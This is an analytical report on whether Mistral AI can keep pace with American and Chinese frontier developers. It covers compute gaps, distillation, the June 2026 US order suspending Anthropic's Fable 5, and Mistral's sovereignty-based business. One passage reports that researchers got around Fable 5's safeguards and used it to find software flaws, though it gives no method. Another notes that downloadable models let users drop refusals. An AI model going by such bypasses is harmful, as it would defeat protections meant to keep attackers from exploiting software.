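Chinese developers are the best test of whether a smaller budget is enough. US export controls limit the chips they can buy. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, and its report *The finances of AI* puts the AI revenue of China's six leading AI companies at about 10% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined. Yet in early December 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was only about three months behind the best closed models.

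DeepSeek-R1 is the most famous example. Epoch AI estimates that training it took a tenth of the computation used for o1, which it nearly matched on some tests. But the o1 figure is close to a guess, and Epoch AI thinks many claims about how cheap R1 was are overstated.

These companies may also have more computing power than their Chinese data centres suggest. They can rent chips abroad from cloud companies, and smugglers bring some chips into China. Huawei's Horinger site, one of China's largest AI data centres, has only 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. But a developer doesn't need the largest site to train a good model.

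Z.ai's GLM-5.3 scored six points higher than Mistral's Large 4 on the Artificial Analysis index, and Z.ai spent only $216 million on outside computing power for research in the year to mid-2025. It has probably spent much more since. Even so, a shortage of chips is a much better explanation for Mistral's gap with Anthropic than for its gap with Z.ai.

### How much comes from distillation?

Chinese developers may owe part of their success to distilling the American models they compete with. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on large numbers of answers from a stronger one. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude, and counted more than 13 million exchanges by MiniMax alone.

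Distillation works up to a point. DeepSeek distilled R1 into several smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. On doctoral-level science questions, R1 scored 71.5%, while the distilled models scored 62.1% with 32 billion parameters, 49.1% with 7 billion and 33.8% with 1.5 billion. R1 can be distilled with about 4 billion tokens, while MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude, by Epoch AI's estimate.

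How much computing power distillation saves is disputed, partly because the answer depends on the test. Epoch AI found that distillation cut the computing power needed by a factor of several on the science questions and by a factor of a hundred or more on a mathematics test. Across a broad range of abilities, it tentatively concludes that distillation makes training several times more efficient, but probably not ten times.

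Several things limit what a developer gains from distillation. Distilled models often do worse on questions that need a lot of factual knowledge. A developer still has to run its own reinforcement learning to get a model that handles many kinds of task. And the owner of the strongest model can refuse to sell access to it, or sell only to chosen customers.

It is also hard to prove which developers have trained on another model's output. Testers found that Z.ai's GLM-5 often identified itself as Claude, but a model could learn to do that from AI-written text on the public web. Mistral says it trained Large 4 "from scratch", which means that it did not start from another developer's model, but this leaves open whether any of the training text came from one.

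### Why the leaders stay ahead

More efficient training helps a latecomer catch up only if the latecomer gains more from it than the leader does. If a new method makes both six times as efficient, a tenfold gap in computing power remains tenfold. Tabarrok (2026) makes a similar point about prices in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*. He considers the threat from open models smaller than it looks because frontier developers also sell ever cheaper models at each level of performance.

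Richer and poorer developers also learn methods from each other. OpenAI can study the weights Mistral publishes, though Mistral can't study OpenAI's. Researchers have moved from OpenAI to Mistral, and richer companies can hire them back. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.

Inventing better methods also takes computing power, because an idea that works in a small model may fail in a large one. Some methods save more computing power as training runs get bigger, so the largest developers gain the most from them. This may be why Google and OpenAI made so many of the important advances, including modern language models and reasoning. Copying an advance also takes time, since even a developer that understood a rival's new model on the day of its release might need three months to train its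 own.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* attributes progress at the frontier mainly to more training compute and only modestly to better methods. The largest efficiency gains came below the frontier, where the computing power needed for modest capabilities fell by a factor of up to 8,000. This fits the record of the open-weight developers, who have been very good at reproducing known abilities with less computing power but have rarely been first to new ones.

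Newer kinds of training may favour well-funded developers even more. In reinforcement learning, the model has to attempt each task many times. An attempt at a short mathematics problem might take a few thousand tokens, but an agent repairing a large program may work for hours. If attempts become a hundred times longer, a developer has to generate a hundred times as much text for the same number of attempts. Running the best models on tests has become 3 to 18 times more expensive each year, according to *The Price of Progress* (2025), even as reaching older levels of performance got cheaper.

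The most worrying possibility for a small developer is that AI will speed up AI research. OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at public prices, had recently been doubling about every month, according to an October 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. At that rate it would grow about 4,000-fold in a year, so the pace can't last long, but it shows how quickly the work is changing. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's stock market filing as a plan built around AI that improves AI, with a warning that the company will lose to its rivals if it doesn't develop such AI.

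*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) includes a simple model in which a developer's pace of progress equals the research productivity of its current AI multiplied by the square root of its research computing power. In this model, quadrupling computing power only doubles the pace, and a developer with equally productive AI but a hundredth of its rival's computing power would move at a tenth of the rival's speed.

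That part of the model favours Mistral, but in the other part, research productivity rises with the quality of the AI doing the research, so the developer with the best AI pulls further ahead. The square root is assumed rather than measured. Mistral can buy coding agents from its rivals, but not the models they keep for internal use.

Epoch AI concluded in April 2026 that developers with a tenth of the leaders' computing power probably can't make up the whole difference. It described its evidence as limited and did not rule out a breakthrough that would change this conclusion.

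### Last year's frontier and today's

The two sides are partly answering different questions. A small developer can match last year's best models because the cost of reaching that level keeps falling, but matching today's best is much harder because the leading developers have the same methods and more chips.

A simple calculation converts a shortage of computing power into a delay. Suppose the leaders' computing power grows fourfold a year, as OpenAI's did in 2024 and 2025, and better methods cut the computing needed for a given result to a sixth each year. The effective computing power behind the best models then grows 24-fold a year. A follower with a tenth as much, growing at the same rate, would be about 0.72 years behind, or nearly nine months, because 24 raised to the power of 0.72 is about 10.

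| Leader's advantage in computing power | Delay if methods improve threefold a year | Delay if methods improve sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 5 months | 4 months |
| 10 times | 11 months | 9 months |
| 30 times | 16 months | 13 months |
| 100 times | 22 months | 17 months |

Mistral's estimated lag of six to nine months corresponds to having roughly 3 to 11 times less computing power. But OpenAI probably spends about 40 times as much on each large model, which should put Mistral more than a year behind. Copied methods could explain much of the difference, as could distillation if Mistral uses it. OpenAI may also get less out of each extra dollar, or the tests may make Large 4 look closer to the frontier than it is. The calculation is too rough to show which of these explanations is right. If the leaders' training runs have grown more slowly than their total computing power, as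 Epoch AI found for GPT-5, the expected delays would be even longer.

A delay is expensive even if it never grows. Roodman and Bye found that prices fall fastest just after a level of performance first appears, by about 66% a quarter. At that rate, the price has already dropped by about 90% when a developer arrives six to nine months late. Their tests don't cover most business uses, where prices may fall more slowly.

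### What 200 MW or 1 GW would change

Mistral's planned data centres would give it about as much computing power as the leaders had a few years earlier. Epoch AI measures capacity in H100 equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would do the same work. The figures for Mistral below assume Blackwell chips that each need 2.2 kilowatts and are 2.5 times as fast as an H100.

| | Power | H100 equivalents |
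|---|---|---|
| Large 4's training cluster | about 8 MW | 9,500 |
| Mistral, 2026 | 44 MW | 50,000 |
| OpenAI, end of 2023 | 200 MW | 103,000 |
| **Mistral's target for the end of 2027** | **200 MW** | **230,000** |
| OpenAI, end of 2024 | 600 MW | 386,000 |
| **Mistral's target for 2030** | **1 GW** | **1.1 million** |
| Anthropic, end of 2025 | not disclosed | 1.2 million |
| OpenAI, end of 2025 | 1.9 GW | 1.7 million |

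Mistral will do somewhat better than this, because the Vera Rubin chips planned for Borlänge should deliver more computing per megawatt. But its customers will use part of the capacity. The Large 4 cluster would draw only about a fifth of Mistral's 44 MW, leaving the rest for experiments, other models and paying users.

If Mistral had 200 MW of capacity and devoted a quarter of it to one training run for three months, the run could be nine times the size of Large 4's. It would use about $150 million worth of GPU time at $3 per GPU-hour. With 1 GW, the run could be 45 times the size of Large 4's and use about $750 million worth. OpenAI can probably afford a run of about that larger size for each of its big models in 2026, four years before Mistral could do one.

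The greater benefit of 200 MW might be in research. With a quarter of that capacity, Mistral could repeat Large 4's two-month run in ten days. It could test many more ideas at a realistic scale and find out sooner which fail.

Whether Mistral's delay shrinks depends on how fast its capacity grows compared with its rivals'. To go from 44 MW in mid-2026 to 200 MW at the end of 2027, its capacity would need to grow about 2.8-fold a year, almost as fast as OpenAI's power capacity grew in 2024 and 2025. Reaching 1 GW by the end of 2030 would then take growth of only 1.7-fold a year. Mistral could therefore roughly keep its place through 2027 and then fall further behind, unless the leaders' expansion slows.

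## Can Mistral succeed without the best model?

Mistral can probably build a good business without the best model, because some customers will accept a weaker one if they can control it. But control alone seems to account for only about a quarter of Mistral's sales, and rivals can offer much of the same control.

The commercial case for Mistral has four premises:

1. Some buyers value control over their AI more than the last increment of capability.
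2. American and Chinese suppliers cannot fully offer that control.
3. Mistral can.
4. Enough buyers will pay for it.

Such buyers exist, but it is too early to tell whether enough of them will pay. How far Mistral's offer differs from its rivals' depends on what a buyer means by control.

### Who buys from Mistral?

Mistral AI says it had more than 125 large customers by September 2026, including Airbus, ASML and HSBC. Its home page, *#1 in Sovereign AI*, also lists the insurer AXA, the carmaker BMW and the European Space Agency. In May, Mensch testified under oath to a French parliamentary inquiry into the country's digital dependence and also named the carmaker Stellantis, the state employment agency France Travail and Dinum, the government's digital directorate (official transcript, Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 42*, 2026).

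A list of customers is weak evidence that buyers will give up capability for control. A bank can buy from both Mistral and Anthropic and use each where it works best. The home page also shows the logos of Cisco and Snowflake, two American companies with little reason to seek protection from American law.

The geography of Mistral's sales suggests more strongly that customers have reasons besides quality to buy from it. Mensch told the inquiry that about 30% of revenue came from France and 75% from Europe. Press reports in both February and August put the European share nearer 60%, so the figures may count different things. France has only about 3% of the world's economy, and a company that sold purely on quality would not depend on it so heavily. Some of this is an ordinary home advantage, since Mistral's engineers are nearby and speak the language.

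Mensch estimated at the hearing that public bodies account for about 20% of Mistral's software revenue, with half of that share coming from France. Most of the software revenue therefore comes from companies, which have to justify the purchase commercially.

The most direct evidence is Mensch's remark at Davos that about a quarter of Mistral's business came from customers who wanted control. At February's run rate, that is about $100 million a year, a real but small market.

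### The suspension of Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government gave Mistral its best sales argument yet. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it received an order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June to immediately block every foreign national from using both models, whether inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

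A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order an escalation in the use of export controls on AI models.

The government acted after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify software flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the danger was small because several weaker models, including Kimi K2.7 from China's Moonshot, could find the same flaws. Anthropic then trained a new filter to block the technique. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Bove (2026) called the outcome a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after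 a two-week government standoff*. Mythos 5 came back more slowly. A group of American organisations regained access after the government approved it on 26 June, while Anthropic was still working to restore access for its international partners.

The episode shows that a foreign customer can lose access to an American model within hours, even when neither the customer nor the developer is at fault. Mensch had warned the French inquiry of this risk a month earlier. But the suspension lasted less than three weeks, and customers could use older Claude models in the meantime.

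For many companies, an interruption of that kind would not justify using a permanently weaker model. Suppose a company gains €10 million a year from using Fable 5 and would gain €9 million from a weaker model that nobody can take away. A 19-day suspension with no substitute would cost it about €520,000, while the weaker model would cost it €1 million every year. The company would therefore be better off with Fable 5 even if such a suspension happened every year.

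The calculation changes when a suspension does more damage than the loss of the AI's ordinary benefits. If each day without the model cost a payments company €1 million, a 19-day suspension would cost €19 million. Even if this happened only once every ten years, the average loss would be €1.9 million a year, enough to make the weaker model the better choice. Armies, hospitals and power companies may be in a similar position.

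Another, cheaper precaution is to use the best American model every day and keep a downloaded one in reserve. A customer that did this would be well protected and might pay Mistral very little.

### Four kinds of control

Buyers who ask for sovereignty may want to decide where their data is processed, whose law applies to it, who can switch the service off, or who makes the hardware. Mistral does well on some of these and badly on others. The table compares its European service with two alternatives.

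| | Open-weight model on the customer's own servers | Mistral's European service | American cloud company's European service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the data is processed | customer's site | EU and nearby countries, with limited exceptions | usually the EU |
| Whose law applies | the customer's country's | mainly European | European and American |
| Who can switch it off | the customer | Mistral | the provider, possibly on US orders |
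| Who makes the main chips | usually Nvidia | Nvidia | Nvidia or the cloud company |

The location of the data is the easiest to arrange. Since August, customers have been able to choose whether Mistral runs their requests in Europe or the United States. They pay 10% more for a guaranteed location, according to Mistral's *Regional inference*, and must send their requests to a separate address, because the ordinary one doesn't guarantee where they will run. The European address uses data centres in the EU and in European Free Trade Association countries, such as Norway and Switzerland.

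The guarantee does not cover account details, billing or usage statistics, which Mistral may handle elsewhere. Mistral's agents, file storage and batch processing don't work at the regional addresses, so customers who use them lose the guarantee for that work. The company also allows "limited, safeguarded transfers" to subcontractors outside the chosen region. These terms are common for cloud services, and American cloud companies have long let European customers choose where to process their data, so location alone gives Mistral little advantage.

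The law matters more, because a server's location does not determine which governments can demand the data on it. The US Cloud Act of 2018 lets American authorities require companies under US jurisdiction to hand over data they control, wherever they store it. In June 2025, Microsoft France's legal director testified under oath to a French Senate inquiry that he could not guarantee that French public data would never go to US authorities without France's agreement, though he said such a transfer had never happened.

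Audrey Herblin-Stoop, Mistral's head of public affairs, told the 2026 inquiry that a cloud is sovereign only if no foreign entity controls the company and its data can never come under American jurisdiction. A European subsidiary, she said, is not enough. Mistral comfortably meets the first condition. American venture capital firms hold less than 30% of it, according to Mensch, and Samsung and Nvidia are also minority shareholders. The second may be harder to meet, because the Cloud Act can also apply to foreign companies that do enough business in the United States, where Mistral sells its services and offers a regional address. It is unclear how far an American court's powers would extend to its French data centres.

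American companies have worked hard to protect European customers' data from American demands. Amazon opened a separate European cloud in Germany in January 2026, with local management and staff who live in the EU. Google and Microsoft license their cloud software to French-owned operators. Thales controls S3NS, which runs Google's software, while Orange and Capgemini own Bleu, which runs Microsoft's. These arrangements protect data much better than an ordinary cloud contract does, and are good enough for many companies. Thales, Orange and Capgemini all do business with Mistral too.

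Mistral's case is strongest on the question of who can cut off access to a model. The June order applied to people rather than places, so a European data centre would not have kept Fable 5 available to Europeans. An American developer can promise to fight such an order in court, but it must obey in the meantime. But once a customer has downloaded an open-weight model, neither the developer nor its government can take it back. Companies can run Large 4 on their own computers and servers, as Euronews reported in *Mistral releases latest AI model for download* (2026). For those who prefer a hosted service, Mistral promises a European version of Large 4 that it will operate under European law, without other digital service providers.

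Downloading a model also gives the customer control over what it will do. A security team that wants to test its own systems can set its own rules for Large 4, without the refusals it would get from some closed models, though attackers can download it too. Mistral also argues that losing access to a model during a cyberattack would be a security risk, which is a fair point after June.

But the protection comes from being able to download the model, and other companies also offer downloadable models. Z.ai (also called Zhipu) released GLM-5.2 under the very permissive MIT licence with no regional restrictions, according to *Zhipu’s GLM-5.2 is the new top open model*. A German manufacturer that runs GLM-5.2 on its own machines sends no data to China, and Z.ai cannot switch the model off. The same is true of American open-weight models such as Amazon's Ergo. FrenchWeb's *MISTRAL veut peser dans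 l’industrie de l'IA* (2026) concludes that openness no longer sets Mistral apart.

Some buyers will still refuse a Chinese model because they can't fully check what its developer trained it to do. An army could also hardly bring in Z.ai's engineers to adapt it. These buyers have far fewer alternatives to Mistral, but they are a smaller group than all the buyers who want control.

The hardware is the weakest part of Mistral's claim to independence, because the US government could stop Nvidia from supplying more chips. Mistral's existing chips would keep working, so customers would notice nothing at first. But the company could not expand, which would end its plan for a gigawatt of capacity, and its machines would gradually become outdated. Unlike the sudden loss of Fable 5, this would leave Europe time to negotiate.

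### Is Mistral independent of the United States?

Mensch claimed that Mistral's offer was "fully independent from U.S. players", but three months later he said under oath that Europe obviously could not compete in AI without depending on companies from outside it. The later statement is the accurate one. Mistral depends on Nvidia for chips, on American investors for part of its capital, and on Microsoft as a large customer that also helps to sell its models.

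Mensch gave the inquiry a better argument for Mistral, based on bargaining power. He said Europe should think of sovereignty as leverage rather than isolation. A continent that imports all its digital services has nothing to withhold in a dispute, so it needs to produce some of them and export a few to be able to negotiate. By his figures, Europe buys about 80% of its digital services from the big American cloud companies.

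For this argument to work, Mistral has to be good enough for Europe to manage if it lost access to American models, but it doesn't have to be independent at every level. The argument may persuade a government, but it is much less likely to persuade a company, which would pay for a weaker model itself while the whole continent benefited from the stronger bargaining position.

### From model maker to cloud company

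Mistral has responded by selling much more than its own models. In August it began hosting GLM-5.2, which it serves unmodified, according to Mistral's *Z.ai GLM 5.2* (2026). By the end of September it was directing customers to the newer GLM-5.3. TechCentral.ie's *Mistral to host external models, GLM first* (2026) suggests customers might use Mistral's models for general tasks and GLM-5.2 for complex coding.

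That division of labour was an awkward admission for a company that develops coding models, though Large 4 has since caught up with GLM-5.3 on some coding tests. The arrangement was also sensible, because a customer that wants GLM under European law can now stay with Mistral instead of finding another cloud provider, and Z.ai has already paid to train the model. But any cloud company can host GLM on the same free terms, so competition should keep the profit on it low.

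Custom models are harder to copy. Mistral's Forge product lets companies train models on their own documents and processes, in the same environment Mistral used to train Large 4. Mensch said some private customers sign up for five or seven years. He also told the inquiry that European companies are slow to buy but more open to partnerships, which American rivals find hard to imitate. If he is right, these customers will also take a long time to leave Mistral.

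Mistral has also changed how it gives models away. Mistral says it released Large 3 in December 2025 under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets any company host the model and sell access to it. For another model that year, it used its stricter *Modified MIT License* (2025), which withholds the free rights from companies with revenue above $20 million a month. Mistral's own revenue would have exceeded that limit by January 2026.

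Large 4 reportedly has a different restriction, which requires companies that resell it as a service to pay Mistral. This would stop a large cloud company from undercutting Mistral with Mistral's own model, while customers could still run it themselves. But it would weaken Mistral's promise that customers are "never locked into a single vendor's roadmap, pricing or availability", because a customer without its own GPUs could move Large 4 only to a provider that had a deal with Mistral.

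### Has Mistral given up on the frontier?

Some critics regard the change as a retreat. *Qu'est-il advenu de la startup française Mistral AI ?* describes a company that set out to compete directly with OpenAI, lost ground because it lacked computing power and money, and became a specialist in European sovereignty. Le Monde Informatique's *Mistral a-t-il déjà perdu ou compris où se repositionner ?* agrees that Mistral would be a poor bet in a race to build the biggest model. But the columnist expects companies eventually to demand the same security, predictability and control from AI as from their other software, and thinks Mistral is well placed to provide them. He may be a little generous, since he became interested in Mistral again when it hired a marketing chief, Brian Hall, who had once recruited him to Amazon.

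Mistral denies that it has given up on frontier models. In September it called frontier research "the foundation underpinning its infrastructure, products and sovereignty", and a month later it released its largest model, which has a trillion parameters. A company that had given up would not have trained a model of that size when it could host GLM for free. FrenchWeb points out that a competitive model also gives Mistral more freedom to adapt its products, and makes its infrastructure more credible because its own researchers have to use it.

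Mensch's other answer is that income from infrastructure will pay for research. He told the inquiry that a gigawatt costs about $50 billion over five years, or $10 billion a year, and can bring in about $20 billion annually. That would leave half the revenue after direct costs, a gross margin of 50%. He said margins on ordinary cloud services, such as databases and storage, are too thin for a small company to grow. He plans to start with AI and add those services once Mistral is big enough.

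His revenue figure is optimistic. At 2.2 kilowatts per GPU, $20 billion a year per gigawatt requires every GPU to earn about $5 an hour around the clock. OpenAI's contract with Oracle works out at about $3.35 an hour. Mistral can earn more by selling the output of its own models than by renting out bare machines, but only if customers will pay for those models. Hosting GLM is closer to the low-margin business that Mensch wants to avoid.

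Mistral is also too small for the plan to work yet. Mensch said it was spending a billion, presumably in euros (about $1.18 billion), on research and development in 2026, but it is likely to earn roughly $640 million that year. The next table shows how much capacity Mistral would have to sell, around the clock, to cover its research spending.

| | At Mensch's margin | At $3.35 per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|
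| Yearly revenue per GPU | $44,000 | $29,300 |
| Yearly cost per GPU | $22,000 | $20,000 |
| Left over for research | $22,000 | $9,300 |
| **Capacity Mistral would have to sell** | **about 120 MW** | **about 280 MW** |

The right-hand column leaves out staff and repairs, so the requirement at that price would be higher. Mistral had 44 MW in 2026, some of it used for training. With Les Ulis, Borlänge and a further 80 MW project in France, which Mensch mentioned for 2027, it would have about 157 MW. Infrastructure could therefore start to fund a large share of the research in 2028 if Mistral finds customers for most of its capacity, but until then shareholders are funding both.

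### Who would leave if the gap grew?

Software teams that pay by the token would probably leave first. They can switch suppliers by changing a few lines of code, and they notice quickly when a rival's model fixes bugs that theirs can't. Customers in the United States would have little reason to stay unless Mistral was much cheaper. Some customers in Asia and the Middle East might stay, since they have reason to worry about American export controls.

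Companies that run Mistral's models on their own servers would find it almost as easy to leave. They could replace Large 4 with a better open-weight model and keep all the control they have now. Mistral might still earn something by helping some of them switch or by hosting the new model, but it would lose their licence fees.

Companies that use AI for routine work could stay with Mistral for years. A model that accurately reads invoices or translates manuals will still do so after Anthropic releases a better one, and replacing it takes time and testing. Customers with heavily adapted models have even more to redo. The first buyers of European Compute Units would stay because they have committed for about five years.

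Defence ministries are Mistral's most loyal customers and may suffer most if it falls further behind the best models. Mensch told the inquiry that it was unthinkable to let Mythos scan the French army's code. But an attacker with a stronger model may find flaws in that code before the army finds them with a weaker one. If Mistral fell far enough behind, a ministry would have to choose between a foreign model it could not fully trust and a European one that missed too many flaws. The ministry might well pay Mistral to improve its model instead, though no government appears to have offered anything close to the cost of a frontier model.

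Mistral could not support its present plans if it kept only the customers who chose it for control. At a quarter of its $1 billion revenue target, they would bring in $250 million a year, less than half the $564 million that its main French and Swedish sites would cost. It therefore also has to keep many of the customers who chose it because its models worked well once adapted.
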